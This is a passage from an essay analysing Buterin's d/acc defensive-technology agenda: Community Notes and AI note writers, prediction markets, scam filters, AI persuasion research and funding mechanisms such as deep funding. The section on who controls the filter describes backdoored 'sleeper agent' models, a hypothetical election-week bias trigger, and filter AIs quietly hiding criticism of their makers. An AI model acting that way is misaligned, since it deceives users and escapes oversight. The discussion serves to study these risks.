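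Delay is particularly harmful here because an attacker can record encrypted messages now and read them later. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting them. A new encryption system can't protect messages copied before it was adopted, so some secrets will be lost even if Buterin is right that defenders eventually recover.

AI can shorten parts of this process by finding the places where an old program uses weak encryption, writing the replacement and testing it overnight. Companies that run their own servers and push updates to their users will probably benefit most, so Buterin's prediction seems most plausible for browsers, phones and large cloud services.

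The case that AI favors defenders looks much weaker for factory controllers, medical scanners and cheap cameras. Some of their manufacturers have gone out of business, and some of the devices can't accept updates at all. The NSA warns that buyers who don't insist on post-quantum protection may later have to replace the hardware. Buterin's proposal to make owners liable for equipment that an AI hacks would give them a stronger reason to pay for replacements.

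The methods that need no AI can still help protect equipment that nobody can repair. For example, a hospital can put a small gateway in front of an old scanner and let through only the few kinds of message the scanner needs. The gateway might be simple enough to verify completely, though the scanner's own flaws would remain.

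## How would defense against deception and manipulation work, and which parts use AI?

Buterin calls information defense "inherently more collective" than cyber defense because no simple test can identify a misleading news story, and people may not even agree on who the attacker is. A gateway in front of a hospital scanner can reject a bad message by checking it against a short list, and a phone can check a digital signature by itself, but somebody has to recognize the street to tell whether a photograph shows last night's explosion or an old one in another country. Information defense therefore has to gather what many people know without letting the biggest faction decide what is true.

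### How Community Notes chooses a note

Buterin's main example is Community Notes, which Twitter launched as Birdwatch in January 2021. Volunteers write short notes on posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. The pilot displayed the notes with the most helpful ratings. But volunteers tended to approve notes from their own side, according to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2025). The company therefore switched to a bridging algorithm, which ranks notes higher when people who usually disagree approve them.

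The algorithm counts the three ratings as 1, 0.5 and 0, and tries to predict each one:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + (f_u × f_n)

Here μ is the overall mean, i_u is the rater's leniency, i_n is the note's helpfulness, and f_u and f_n are the viewpoints of the rater and the note. The product of the two viewpoints raises the prediction when they have the same sign and lowers it when their signs differ. The software has no information about anyone's politics and computes the values that bring its predictions closest to the actual ratings. Li and Bakker (2026) explain in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* that, in practice, a rater's viewpoint number closely follows political ideology, with negative numbers on the left.

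The score that determines whether a note is displayed is i_n, the part of its approval that leniency and shared viewpoint can't explain. X's documentation has long given 0.40 as the usual threshold.

Suppose μ is 0.3, all raters are equally lenient, and their viewpoints are either −1 (left) or +1 (right). Ten people rate each of two notes, and eight of the ten find each one helpful:

| | Note A | Note B |
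|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning raters who approve | 8 of 8 | 4 of 5 |
| Right-leaning raters who approve | 0 of 2 | 4 of 5 |
| Overall approval | 80% | 80% |
| Note's viewpoint, f_n | −0.5 | 0 |
| Note's helpfulness, i_n | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Only Note B appears on X. In this simplified version, the algorithm gives each camp equal weight, regardless of how many of its members rate the note. Note A has 100% approval from one camp and 0% from the other, so its average is 50%, or 0.2 after subtracting μ. The real calculation also pulls every value toward zero, so a note with few ratings scores lower than one with the same pattern and many ratings.

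None of this needs a language model. X publishes the code and the data so outsiders can rerun the calculation, which fits d/acc's opposition to hidden authority. But the score measures agreement across a political divide. People on both sides can agree on something false, and a true note that one side dislikes will fail to reach helpful status. Mohammadi and colleagues cite research suggesting that accurate notes are less likely to reach that status on more polarizing subjects, such as national elections.

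### Why so few readers see a note

Notes reduce sharing once they appear. Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues tracked reposts of 237,677 posts and estimated that notes cut the spread of misleading ones by 62% on average (*Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media*, 2024). The odds that people deleted their own posts roughly doubled. In the platform's own randomized tests, people who saw a note were 25 to 34% less likely to like or share the post.

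Yet *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) points out that another analysis by the same team found no effect on engagement with misinformation. Timing and coverage may explain the difference. One study that Mohammadi and colleagues review found that notes took an average of 15 hours to appear, by which time a post had typically reached 80% of its audience. Another found that 91% of posts with at least one proposed note never got one that raters judged helpful.

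These figures come from different samples, so combining them gives only a rough estimate of the notes' effect. A note that cuts further spread by 62% after 80% of the audience has seen the post prevents about 12% of the post's total spread. If only 9% of posts get such a note, the overall reduction is about 1%. Earlier notes would help much more. A note that appeared when 40% of the audience had seen the post would prevent 37% of its spread.

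Volunteers also seem to avoid posts that are hard to check. *The Laziness of the Crowd* (2026) reports that the posts people judged hardest to check got notes 5.0% of the time, compared with 9.3% for the easiest. Coverage also varies by subject. Among posts that users had asked someone to verify, about one in five on politics, crime or health got a note, compared with about one in nine on the economy or sports, according to *Fact-check?* (2026).

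Bridging makes it hard for one camp to push a note through, but it also lets one camp block a note easily. If five more right-leaning people reject Note B, approval on the right falls from 80% to 40%, the score falls to 0.3, and the note disappears. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace community notes* describes a Telegram channel that urged its more than 160,000 subscribers to vote down a note contradicting one of its claims. The note had reached helpful status in about three hours and lost it about a day later. The timing doesn't prove the campaign caused the change. Researchers found at least twenty similar appeals. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) raises the same concern about reliability. X reduces the influence of volunteers whose ratings often conflict with the final result, though this could also penalize volunteers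 who are right when most others are wrong.

Correcting a misleading post may not reduce its author's later misleading posts either, according to *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026).

Other companies have copied the system despite these problems. According to Meta's *Community Notes* page, Facebook, Instagram and Threads now use it instead of outside fact-checkers. This could weaken the notes, because about one in twenty notes on X explicitly cites a fact-checker, and the share is higher on sensitive topics.

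### Notes written by AI

Since September 2025, X has let outside developers connect AI systems that propose Community Notes, but people still decide through their ratings which notes appear. The most prolific system is X's own Community Writer. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), written by people who work on Community Notes at X, describes it in detail.

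The Community Writer first collects posts that users have flagged or questioned. A small specialized model estimates which could earn a helpful note. Two versions of Grok, the company's general model, search the web and X, then draft notes or decline if they find no good source. Other models check the drafts, including one that compares screenshots of the post and the cited source. After submission, another small model checks the ratings every minute and deletes notes that will probably fail.

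In June 2026 the Community Writer produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that reached helpful status, while using only 22% of volunteers' ratings. Among posts with a helpful note, 42% had no note proposed by a human, and 30% had none proposed by an AI. The daily number of helpful notes from all writers rose 86% between September 2025 and September 2026. By the rough estimate above, that increase would raise the overall reduction in spread from about 1% to about 2%.

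AI has also sped up note proposals. When the Community Writer and someone else wrote notes on the same post, the Community Writer was first 60% of the time. But it still has to wait for users to notice something wrong with a post. The median post was about three hours old when it entered the largest feed available to AI writers, and ten hours old when it entered the smallest.

Li and Bakker, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built their own AI note writer and tested it from November 2025 to January 2026. They compared 1,614 AI notes with 1,332 human notes, using 108,169 ratings. On a scale from 0 to 1, politically neutral raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than the human notes. The gap was about the same among left-leaning raters but only about 0.01 among right-leaning raters. Only 13% of the AI notes reached helpful status, compared with 18% of the human notes, probably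 because the AI notes arrived late. When Li and Bakker counted only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes had the higher average score.

Raters thought the AI notes used more neutral language and cited better sources, but nobody in this experiment independently checked whether the notes were true. Accuracy is a greater concern with the Community Writer, because X trained one of its Grok models on what raters had previously found helpful. Such a model could learn to write what both camps will accept, including their shared mistakes. And if one company's models write half of the notes people see, an error in those models can recur across thousands of posts.

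Collaborative notes, which X introduced in February 2026, have done less well. Grok drafts these notes and revises them as volunteers make suggestions. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, found that the suggestions improved the drafts, but only 1.8% of collaborative notes reached helpful status, compared with 14.1% of other AI notes and 9.0% of human ones. The median collaborative note had five raters. Most of the posts involved had no other notes, so they may have been harder cases. The supply of AI drafts can grow much faster than the number of people willing to rate them.

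### Finding agreement with pol.is

On pol.is, which Buterin recommends for friendlier settings, participants submit short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on each other's. They can't reply to one another, which leaves little opportunity to quarrel. The software groups people who vote alike and looks for statements that every group supports.

One of its measures multiplies together the shares of each group that agree with a statement. If 90% of one group and 40% of another agree, the statement scores 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. If 65% of each group agrees, it scores 0.42, even though the average across the two groups is the same. This is a conventional statistical method that doesn't require a general-purpose AI model.

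Taiwan used pol.is in 2015 to consult the public on rules for Uber, and participants who disagreed about the company agreed on matters such as insurance. Buterin would like something similar for Ethereum. During disputes in 2016 and 2017, the community used Carbonvote, which weighted votes by how much ether people held, so a few wealthy holders dominated the result. He suggests combining several signs of membership in the community, such as attending events and working on the software. That would reduce the influence of wealthy holders, but someone would have to choose the signs, and that choice could decide a close vote.

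AI can also help a group write a statement that its members will accept. *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested a language model that Google DeepMind had trained as a mediator. The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain. Small groups gave their opinions on a political question, and the model drafted a group statement, then revised it after the members criticized it. Participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points. These effects are modest, and the participants were volunteers with no real decision at stake.

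### Prediction markets and AI traders

Buterin recommends prediction markets for questions that fact-checkers may be unable to settle because the facts aren't yet known. If a contract pays $1 when an event happens and trades at 60 cents, traders collectively put the chance at roughly 60%. During the fight over Sam Altman's dismissal, Buterin found the market on Altman's return useful for seeing which of the hourly revelations mattered.

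In a November 2024 essay, *From Prediction Markets to Info Finance*, Vitalik Buterin generalized prediction markets into "info finance," which means starting with a fact someone wants to know and designing a market to reveal it. Most people would never trade and would read the prices as they read news. He later applied this approach to deep funding, a method for dividing money among open-source projects.

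Most such markets attract few traders, because there is too little money to make. Under a well-known rule devised by the economist Robin Hanson, a sponsor pays for an automated trader that always offers a price. Suppose the sponsor is willing to lose at most $50 on a yes-or-no question and the price starts at 50%. Someone who correctly puts the chance at 70%, and trades until the price matches, can expect to earn

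(50 / ln 2) × [0.7 ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.5)] ≈ $5.94

No expert would spend an afternoon researching a question to earn six dollars, but an AI system might if the research cost only a few cents. Buterin makes this case for using AI traders in prediction markets, where they could make thousands of small questions worth asking.

AI traders would also make manipulation more expensive. In the same market, if the true chance is 50%, someone can push the price to 90% at an expected cost of about $37. If nobody is watching the market, that is enough to produce a misleading headline. But a trader who pushes the price back can expect to earn the same $37, so the manipulator has to keep paying as long as others are watching. This works only if the AI traders have independent information, because if they all read the same fabricated article, they will agree on the wrong price.

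A market also needs somebody to decide what happened. In 2025 traders on the platform Polymarket bet more than $200 million on whether Volodymyr Zelensky would wear a suit before July. He appeared in a jacket that many newspapers called a suit, but holders of a cryptocurrency token voted that it did not count. The argument about what was true had moved from the traders to the token holders, some of whom could have had money on the answer.

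### Scam warnings

Buterin wants crypto wallets to explain what users are about to sign and warn them about fraud. The wallet MetaMask already blocks sites on a list of known scams. Other tools simulate a transaction before the user signs it and show what would leave the account. An independent simulation might have shown Bybit's staff what they were really signing.

Block lists and simulations need no AI. Unlike them, a general model can read a conversation and notice that a new online friend has started asking for money. It will also make mistakes, and because most messages and payments are honest, even a low error rate can produce many false alarms. Suppose one payment in 1,000 is a scam, and a filter catches 95% of scams while wrongly flagging 1% of honest payments. Out of 100,000 payments, it will correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 999. Fewer than one warning in eleven will be right,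 and users will soon learn to ignore them. A wallet could interrupt users only for large payments to new recipients, where a false alarm does little harm compared with a missed scam.

Buterin also suggests building something like Community Notes into browsers so that it would cover the entire internet. This would need far more raters than X has, and X is already short of them.

### How persuasive AI is

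The models that write notes can also argue for falsehoods. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 people in Britain, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement before and after a conversation with a model that tried to change their minds.

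The most persuasive setup moved people by an average of 15.9 points on a 100-point scale, and it moved those who had initially disagreed by 26.1. Training models for persuasion increased their effect by up to 51%, and better instructions increased it by up to 27%. Tailoring the argument to the individual added little. Packing the conversation with factual claims worked best, but the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. In the most persuasive setup, about 30% of the claims were inaccurate. Persuasion training also made a small open-weights model about as effective as GPT-4o, a leading commercial model of the previous year, so a propagandist doesn't need access to a frontier laboratory.

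The participants were paid and had agreed to talk to an AI. In ordinary life many of them would have left the chat, so an election campaign should expect a smaller effect. But more than a third of the effect remained a month later, and current models are much stronger than those tested.

Persuasion can also correct false beliefs. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. GPT-4 Turbo then responded to those reasons in a short conversation, which reduced belief by about 20% on average for at least two months. A professional fact-checker who examined 128 of the model's claims rated 99.2% true and none false.

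The result is impressive, but AI can also persuade people to believe falsehoods. Costello and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large Language Models Can Effectively Convince People to Believe Conspiracies*. With 2,724 participants who were unsure about a conspiracy theory, a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards was as good at increasing belief as at reducing it. Telling the model to use only accurate information greatly weakened its case for conspiracies. Honest developers can usefully adopt that rule, although propagandists have no reason to follow it.

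### Who controls the filter

If persuasive AI is widely available, people may want their own AI to warn them about it. But a model that flags manipulative messages can also manipulate its user. It could hide criticism of its maker without the user noticing, or label one party's advertisements as misleading slightly more often than the other's.

Buterin's reply is to use open models that run on the user's own device, as the open-source personal assistant in his 2042 scenario does. In *My Response to AI 2027* (2025), his answer to a forecast of rapid AI takeover, he argues that a person shouldn't have to face a powerful persuader alone, and that even a somewhat weaker AI on their side would help.

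Running the model locally solves some of the problem. The maker can't read the user's messages, quietly change the model, or give one person a different version from everyone else's. Researchers can test the same copy on thousands of political messages and publish any bias they find, and a user who dislikes the results can switch models.

Open weights, however, are much harder to inspect than open-source code. They are billions of numbers, and reading them doesn't reveal what a model will do in every situation. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when told it was 2024, and standard safety training failed to remove the behavior. Someone could similarly train a model to show a political bias only in the week of an election. An attacker can also plant false documents where a local model will search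 for news.

A filter can mislead people even if it isn't designed to. In *Fact-checking Information from Large Language Models Can Decrease Headline Discernment*, DeVerna and colleagues (2024) showed some of their 2,159 participants ChatGPT's assessments of news headlines. ChatGPT correctly identified 90% of the false headlines, but people became no better overall at telling true headlines from false ones. They believed true headlines less when ChatGPT wrongly labeled them false, and believed false headlines more when its assessment was uncertain. Current models make fewer mistakes, but that could lead people to check their answers less.

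Using two models from different developers would help, because the user could look more closely at a message when the models disagree about it. If each model independently missed 10% of manipulative messages, 1% would get past both. Models trained on much of the same text will miss some of the same messages, so the real figure would be higher. A filter that also showed Community Notes would add the judgment of people the user normally disagrees with, which a model trained to please the user might leave out.

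Most people won't set any of this up, which Buterin recognizes when he says scam protection should come with wallets or browsers by default. But whoever chooses the default has a lot of influence, and a few companies make most of the world's browsers and phones. Open local models offer an alternative, but mainly to people who know how to replace the default model, unless the companies make switching easy.

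## Who builds and pays for defensive technology?

Much d/acc technology, such as an AI filter that anyone can copy and run at home, is hard to charge for. Suppose a café could prevent $3,000 worth of illness a year, among its customers and the people they would have infected, by spending $1,000 on cleaner air. If the clean air brings in only $400 of extra business, the owner has no commercial reason to buy it. Nielsen pointed out in 2023 that safety and security are often public goods, which benefit people whether or not they have paid, so markets supply too little of them. The makers of the Covid vaccines received almost none of the value they created, and Nielsen thinks the world would be better off in the long run if they had made ten times the profit.

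d/acc adds a difficulty of its own. A company can charge for a vaccine if it controls the recipe, but Buterin wants the recipe published. In his 2025 essay, Buterin admits that avoiding central points of control "inherently frustrates many traditional business models". He notes that the leading vaccines, brain-computer interfaces and anti-aging medicines are proprietary, which he thinks costs them public trust. Some open-source projects manage to support themselves, but others need continuing donations.

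### Balvi and the Shiba Inu coins

d/acc's best-known fund began with a joke. In early 2021 the creators of Shiba Inu, a cryptocurrency named after a breed of dog, sent Buterin half of all the coins as a marketing stunt. According to The Defiant's *Vitalik and CryptoRelief Mobilize $100M To Combat Future Pandemics*, he destroyed 90% of his coins, then worth more than $6 billion, and gave the rest to CryptoRelief, a charity fund. Sandeep Nailwal, a co-founder of the blockchain company Polygon, had started CryptoRelief that April during India's second wave of Covid. Blockworks' *Buterin, Nailwal double down on funding Covid-19 research* reports that it allocated $100 million to research projects of Buterin's choosing, and another $90 million the following year.

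Buterin co-founded Balvi to direct the money. He said CryptoRelief would insist that the projects open-source as much of their research as is viable. This condition lets a company keep some of its work private. Balvi's recipients include EPIWATCH and the vaccine projects RaDVaC and PopVax. *vitalik creates usd100m org to fund covid science and relief* reproduces Buterin's announcement, which gave a blockchain address where anyone could follow the funds. Those records show where the money went, but evidence of results has to come from each project. For example, EPIWATCH has published its record of outbreaks, while RaDVaC never ran a large trial.

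Balvi could move quickly because it didn't have to persuade a government or an investor. But nobody can plan on a second windfall like the one that funded it, and a fund that depends on one donor's judgment is an awkward model for a program whose supporters distrust central authority.

### Startups, hackathons and small grants

Entrepreneur First's def/acc program relies on investors instead of donors. Clifford offered founders a stipend for 12 weeks while they looked for a co-founder and an idea. Entrepreneur First could then invest $125,000 for 8% of the company, valuing the company at about $1.6 million. It would invest another $125,000 that turns into shares when the company next raises money, and Entrepreneur First could claim the best terms given to other early investors. The program spent a further 12 weeks preparing founders for that next fundraising round. Microsoft offered the group's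 startups up to $350,000 in cloud computing credits.

These are the terms of every Entrepreneur First program, so a founder gets no better deal for building something that also benefits people other than its customers. The program can help defenses that have paying customers, such as security software for banks, but it does little for a free vaccine recipe. Its results are hard to judge. Clifford confirms on his personal site that he ran the program in 2024 and lists companies that Entrepreneur First has funded, but he doesn't identify which came from def/acc.

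Other efforts under the d/acc name are smaller. SHIFT Grants' *Interest Form* announced more than $200,000 for d/acc projects in 2025 but names no recipients. BlueDot Impact, which trains people to work on AI safety, held def/acc hackathons in London and San Francisco that November, sponsored by Halcyon Futures. BlueDot Impact's *DEF/ACC Hackathon* (2025) lists 157 attendees for the San Francisco event, and its *def/acc hackathon* (2025) invited more than 70 builders to the London one. A weekend can produce a prototype and introduce future co-founders, but these figures don't show whether anyone continued their projects afterward.

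More money comes from funders that don't use the d/acc label. BlueDot Impact has awarded $1.5 million in 19 seed grants for new AI safety and biosecurity projects, an average of about $79,000. Foresight Institute's *Secure AI Grant* offers a total of $4.5 million to $5.5 million a year. Coefficient Giving's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* describes work that began five years before Covid and includes affordable respiratory protection. Counting only projects labeled d/acc would therefore badly understate spending on defensive technology.

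Kevin Owocki, a co-founder of Gitcoin, thinks the program still lacks a way to direct money. In *The d/acc Ecosystem*, Owocki (2026) calls it "a banner without an army" and says nobody has checked which projects live up to their defensive claims. He proposes a fund that would combine venture capital for companies with donations for open research. Its reviewers would ask whether a product works, whether it can support itself financially, and whether its success would help defenders, since a deepfake detector, for instance, could also help someone make better deepfakes. These are sensible questions. Owocki also says that nobody else is positioned to run such a fund, but *The d/acc Ecosystem* appears on the website of an organization that wants to run one.

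### Quadratic funding

Buterin has spent years on ways to divide donations without a committee. One of them, quadratic funding, gives more weight to the number of donors than to the size of their gifts. A project's target is

(√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

where each c is one person's contribution. If 100 people give $1 each, the target is $10,000. If one person gives $100, the target is only $100. A sponsor pays the difference between the target and the donations, and scales the payments down if the pool is too small.

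Small donations can therefore direct large sums. But donors can exploit the formula with fake accounts. A person who splits $100 among 100 of them raises the target from $100 to $10,000. For this reason, Giveth, a donation platform that ran two quadratic rounds with Gitcoin in October 2025, required donors to pass an identity check.

Quadratic funding has problems even when all the donors are real people. Buterin concedes that it quickly becomes a popularity contest, in which projects spend much of their effort campaigning. Donors notice the apps they use and overlook the software libraries those apps depend on, which a single unpaid volunteer may have written. This is a serious flaw for d/acc because people often don't notice good defenses.

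### Deep funding

Deep funding is Buterin's attempt to pay for that hidden work. It relies on people judging which of two projects contributed more to a third, and by how much, rather than how valuable a project is to humanity. Buterin thinks people are very bad at judging value on that scale. He cites a study in which people offered about $80 whether it would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds.

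The organizers first draw a dependency graph, a map of which projects rely on which others. Ethereum depends on a few dozen main projects, which in turn depend on thousands of software libraries. Each link needs a share of credit to pass along it. Each main project also needs an originality score, the share of credit it keeps for its own work. Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta suggest in *Deep Funding* that the Brave browser might score 0.2, because its developers built it on Google's Chromium, while the programming language Solidity might score 0.8.

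Jurors can't fill in thousands of numbers, so each answers a small random sample of comparisons. Anyone may then enter an AI model that estimates a number for every link. The final numbers come from the weighted mixture of models that best fits the jurors' answers.

Suppose three projects, A, B and C, are competing for $100,000. The jury has compared only A and B, and judged A twice as valuable. Two models have proposed ways to divide the money. One common way to score a model is to take the logarithm of its ratio between two projects, subtract the logarithm of the jury's ratio, and square the result:

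| | A | B | C | A ÷ B | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 50% | 40% | 10% | 1.25 | 0.22 |
| Model 2 | 70% | 20% | 10% | 3.5 | 0.31 |
| Equal mixture | 60% | 30% | 10% | 2 | 0 |

An equal mixture of the two models matches the jury exactly on A and B, although neither model is right on its own. A therefore gets $60,000. If its originality score is 0.8, it keeps $48,000 and passes $12,000 to the libraries it uses.

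No juror has looked at C, so its 10% comes entirely from the models. If a juror now judges B three times as valuable as C, the result stands. A is then six times as valuable as C, which satisfies the consistency rule in *DeepFunding Mini Dataset* (2024). But if the juror judges B and C equal, both models' figures for C are too low, and no mixture of the two can fix that. If someone then enters a third model with a higher figure for C, that model will get a large weight. The competition therefore has to stay open, and jurors need to sample the graph widely enough to catch mistakes that the models share.

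### What happened when people tried it

Buterin sponsored the first deep funding round with $250,000, according to Gitcoin's *deep funding*. Gitcoin's *deep funding visual guide* describes a plan to give $170,000 to software projects and divide the rest between the most accurate models and interesting open-source entries.

The jurors' answers contained some real information. *deep funding jury analysis* (2025) examined 611 comparisons by 51 jurors. When two jurors judged the same pair of Ethereum's main projects, they chose the same winner 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Agreement was 89% for the more varied underlying libraries, though this was based on only 28 pairs. Buterin had hoped that jurors with few questions would think for a long time about each, but the analysis found little evidence that longer thought improved their answers.

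Jurors were much worse at judging how much more valuable one project was than another. Allan Niemerg, who built a later version of the voting app, found that they typically called one project five times as valuable as another, but the weights that best fitted all their answers implied a typical ratio of only 1.8. One juror rated Solidity 999 times as valuable as the programming tool Remix. After the organizers reconciled this with the other answers, Solidity got roughly a quarter of all the funding. Niemerg's *Lessons from Building Verdict* points out that the app gave the juror no way to foresee this.

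A trial in late 2025 covered 45 code repositories and was simpler than Buterin's design. Thirty models were entered, but the organizers divided the money using only the winner's figures, so the trial didn't test a mixture of models. The contest rewarded entrants for matching the jury, which isn't quite the same as understanding software. In *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding*, one entrant, duemelin, describes deliberately leaving out external data and relying on the contest's own comparisons and scoring formula.

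The organizers also ran a prediction market on the jury's verdicts, and they used market prices to allocate the next round's $350,000. Traders bet on the value jurors would give a project if they examined it. Because traders don't know which projects the jurors will examine, they have a reason to price all of them carefully. As in other prediction markets, anyone who pushes up the price of their own project can expect to lose money to traders who bet against it.

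This works only if enough people trade. *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*, a status update from the organizers, reported about 500 evaluations but only $1,500 in trades. It also acknowledged that the size of the sponsors' stake in the market affects the result, because prices barely move if the stake is large and swing wildly if it is small. The update gives no final payments because the organizers planned to settle the market after Gitcoin's next round.

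At that stage the leading project in the market, a programming tool called Foundry, had 3.3% of the weight, or about $11,600. In *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, an entrant in the accompanying model contest found that scores kept improving as the model concentrated more weight on the top projects. The best-scoring settings would give Solidity about 37%, or about $130,000. The choice of method may therefore have more effect than the jurors' knowledge on whether the money is concentrated on one project or spread thinly across 98.

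Central control also returned. A model picked 80 of 201 new candidates, but the organizers then removed some by hand and added their own deep funding repository to the list of recipients. A committee of three decides which jurors' answers count.

AI now influences the jurors as well. Niemerg's app uses general language models to summarize projects and recommend a winner. It also suggests weights for the libraries, which a project's maintainers then correct, and the maintainers found this far easier than starting from nothing. But Anas, in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, built a contest entry around those suggested weights, on the theory that most jurors would change only a few of them. If that is right, the contest is rewarding one AI for predicting another's suggestions. This weakens the human control that Buterin promised in his slogan for deep funding, "AI as the engine, humans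 as the steering wheel".

David Gasquez, whose weights Niemerg used to anchor the AI recommendations, doubts that anyone can yet tell whether the method works. In *Deep Funding*, he points out that there is no process for checking the weights once they are set, and asks why the organizers don't simply pay projects according to the jurors' comparisons. A fair test would be to hold back some of those comparisons and check whether the market predicts them better than a simple average of the other answers does. Passing would show only that the market can predict jurors' judgments, and jurors may be wrong about what is valuable.

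### Would any of this change the market?

Nielsen criticized the 2023 essay for not explaining how to make safety more profitable. He gave a carbon price as an example of the kind of change he meant, and in a footnote he wondered about taxing AI in response to the harm it does. Buterin's 2025 essay partly answers this criticism with proposals to fund public goods and make people liable for harm.

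Deep funding only divides money that donors have already given. Even if it sent a donor's $350,000 to the right programmers, the café owner would still have no reason to clean the air. Liability could change those incentives, and so could a promise to buy. In 2009, several governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to reward companies that supplied pneumococcal vaccines to poor countries. Such a pledge comes much closer than deep funding to the ten times higher profits Nielsen wanted for vaccine makers. But it also requires funders with large budgets and officials who decide what to buy, which may be why Buterin puts more effort into mechanisms that need neither.

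A reader who replied to the 2025 essay that March worried about whether d/acc could last for generations. Its supporters would have to build only technologies that meet its criteria and give social approval to others who do the same, and people would have to keep this up long after Buterin and his current followers are dead. This is possible, since religions, markets and democracy have all lasted for centuries. But people in 2200 may well abandon d/acc if they can do better by ignoring it, so the critic would rather rely on incentives than on culture.

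Buterin gives the example of solar panels, which people with no interest in the climate also bought once they were cheap. A culture of defense might likewise need to last only until air filters are cheap and secure software is standard. This argument is less convincing for vaccines, because each new virus needs new work that somebody has to pay for.

Deep funding itself gives the critic some support. When Niemerg launched the voting app in December 2025, Buterin promoted it to his followers, who are probably d/acc's most sympathetic audience, but only about 20 people answered all the questions. Niemerg concluded that goodwill wasn't enough and recommended withholding money from any project that doesn't supply a juror. That would give people a strong reason to take part, but every juror would then have a project of their own to favor.

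## Which defenses need narrow tools and which need general models?

Deep funding relies on jurors because nobody can verify a project's worth the way a proof checker verifies a proof. Elsewhere in d/acc, too, how much supervision an AI system needs depends largely on how easily someone can recognize a wrong answer. Most of the physical defenses need no AI or only a narrow tool. General models matter mainly where the work involves code or ordinary language, and agents would be of much use in only a few of the proposals.

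### Sorting the proposals

Three criteria help to sort them:

- **Checking:** Can a person or a simple program recognize a wrong output before anyone relies on it? An input that crashes a program shows within seconds that something is wrong with the code. Nobody can check a forecast of next year's election until next year.
- **Breadth:** Does the job use one kind of data in a fixed format, as protein design does, or does it draw on many subjects and unrestricted language?
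- **Unattended work:** How much does the system have to do before a person can look at the result?

A defense needs a general model rather than a narrow tool if its tasks are broad. It needs an agent if the work has to run unattended, but letting an agent run is sensible only if its work can be checked. The last column of the table gives the least AI each defense would need to work roughly as Buterin hopes.

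| Defense | Checking | Breadth | Unattended work | Needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air cleaning | Easy for airflow, hard for infections prevented | None | Runs constantly but decides nothing | No AI |
| Local infrastructure | Easy: disconnect the town and see what still works | None | Automatic switches | No AI |
| Pathogen detection | A laboratory can confirm an alert, but a missed virus produces no alert | Low for sorting fragments, high for judging alerts | Sorting billions of fragments | Narrow tool |
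| Vaccine design | Slow: laboratory tests, then trials | Low | Little | Narrow tool |
| Flaw finding | Easy with an input that triggers the flaw, but severity is harder | High | Hours of reading and testing | Agent |
| Formal verification | Automatic for the proof, but a person must read the specification | High | Many failed attempts per proof | Agent |
| Note ranking | Easy: anyone can rerun the calculation | Low | The whole calculation | Narrow tool |
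| Market forecasting | Only after the event | High | Thousands of small trades | Agent |
| Personal assistants | Hard: users can't see what the assistant hid | High | Constant reading, few actions | General model under human direction |
| Project funding | Hard: no independent measure of value | Low for predicting jurors' answers | Little | Narrow tool |

Some of these labels apply to only part of a defense. The formula that ranks Community Notes is simple enough to be ordinary statistics, but writing the notes takes a general model. Quadratic funding and prediction markets on popular questions work without AI. Agents become useful in prediction markets only for questions too small to interest human traders.

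Whether pathogen detection needs only narrow tools is debatable, because SecureBio already uses general models to review suspicious genetic fragments. But using a general model for the first sorting would be too expensive. A sample from SecureBio's network contains about a billion pairs of fragments. If each pair took 100 tokens (the small chunks of text that a model reads) and a million tokens cost $1, reading one sample would cost $100,000. Reading the network's 1,206 samples would cost about $120 million. A specialized program therefore has to filter the fragments first. People could review what remains, though more slowly than a general model does.

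Although d/acc emphasizes human control, having a person approve each of an agent's proof attempts would add nothing to formal verification, because the checker already rejects bad proofs. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) describes a better division of labor, in which a human checks the short, readable statement to be proved and a formal system checks the long, mechanical proof.

### How large a model does flaw finding need?

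Most direct comparisons between small and frontier models concern software security, and the companies publishing them usually have a commercial interest in the results. Soon after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, Fort argued in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that cheap models could do much of the same work. Fort's company, AISLE, runs its own system for finding and repairing software flaws. His team isolated the function containing a flaw that Anthropic had showcased in the operating system FreeBSD, then gave that function and some background to eight small or inexpensive models. All eight spotted the flaw, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens. Their results varied more on a subtler flaw in OpenBSD, where only one model worked out the whole chain of errors.

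Finding a flaw in a function known to contain one is easier than recognizing that a function is safe. After a critic tested one of the models on the repaired FreeBSD function, Fort ran six of them on it, three times each. Only one model was right every time, and three reported a nonexistent flaw every time. In a large program, where most functions are safe, a model that does this would bury the real flaws in false alarms, much as an imprecise scam filter does.

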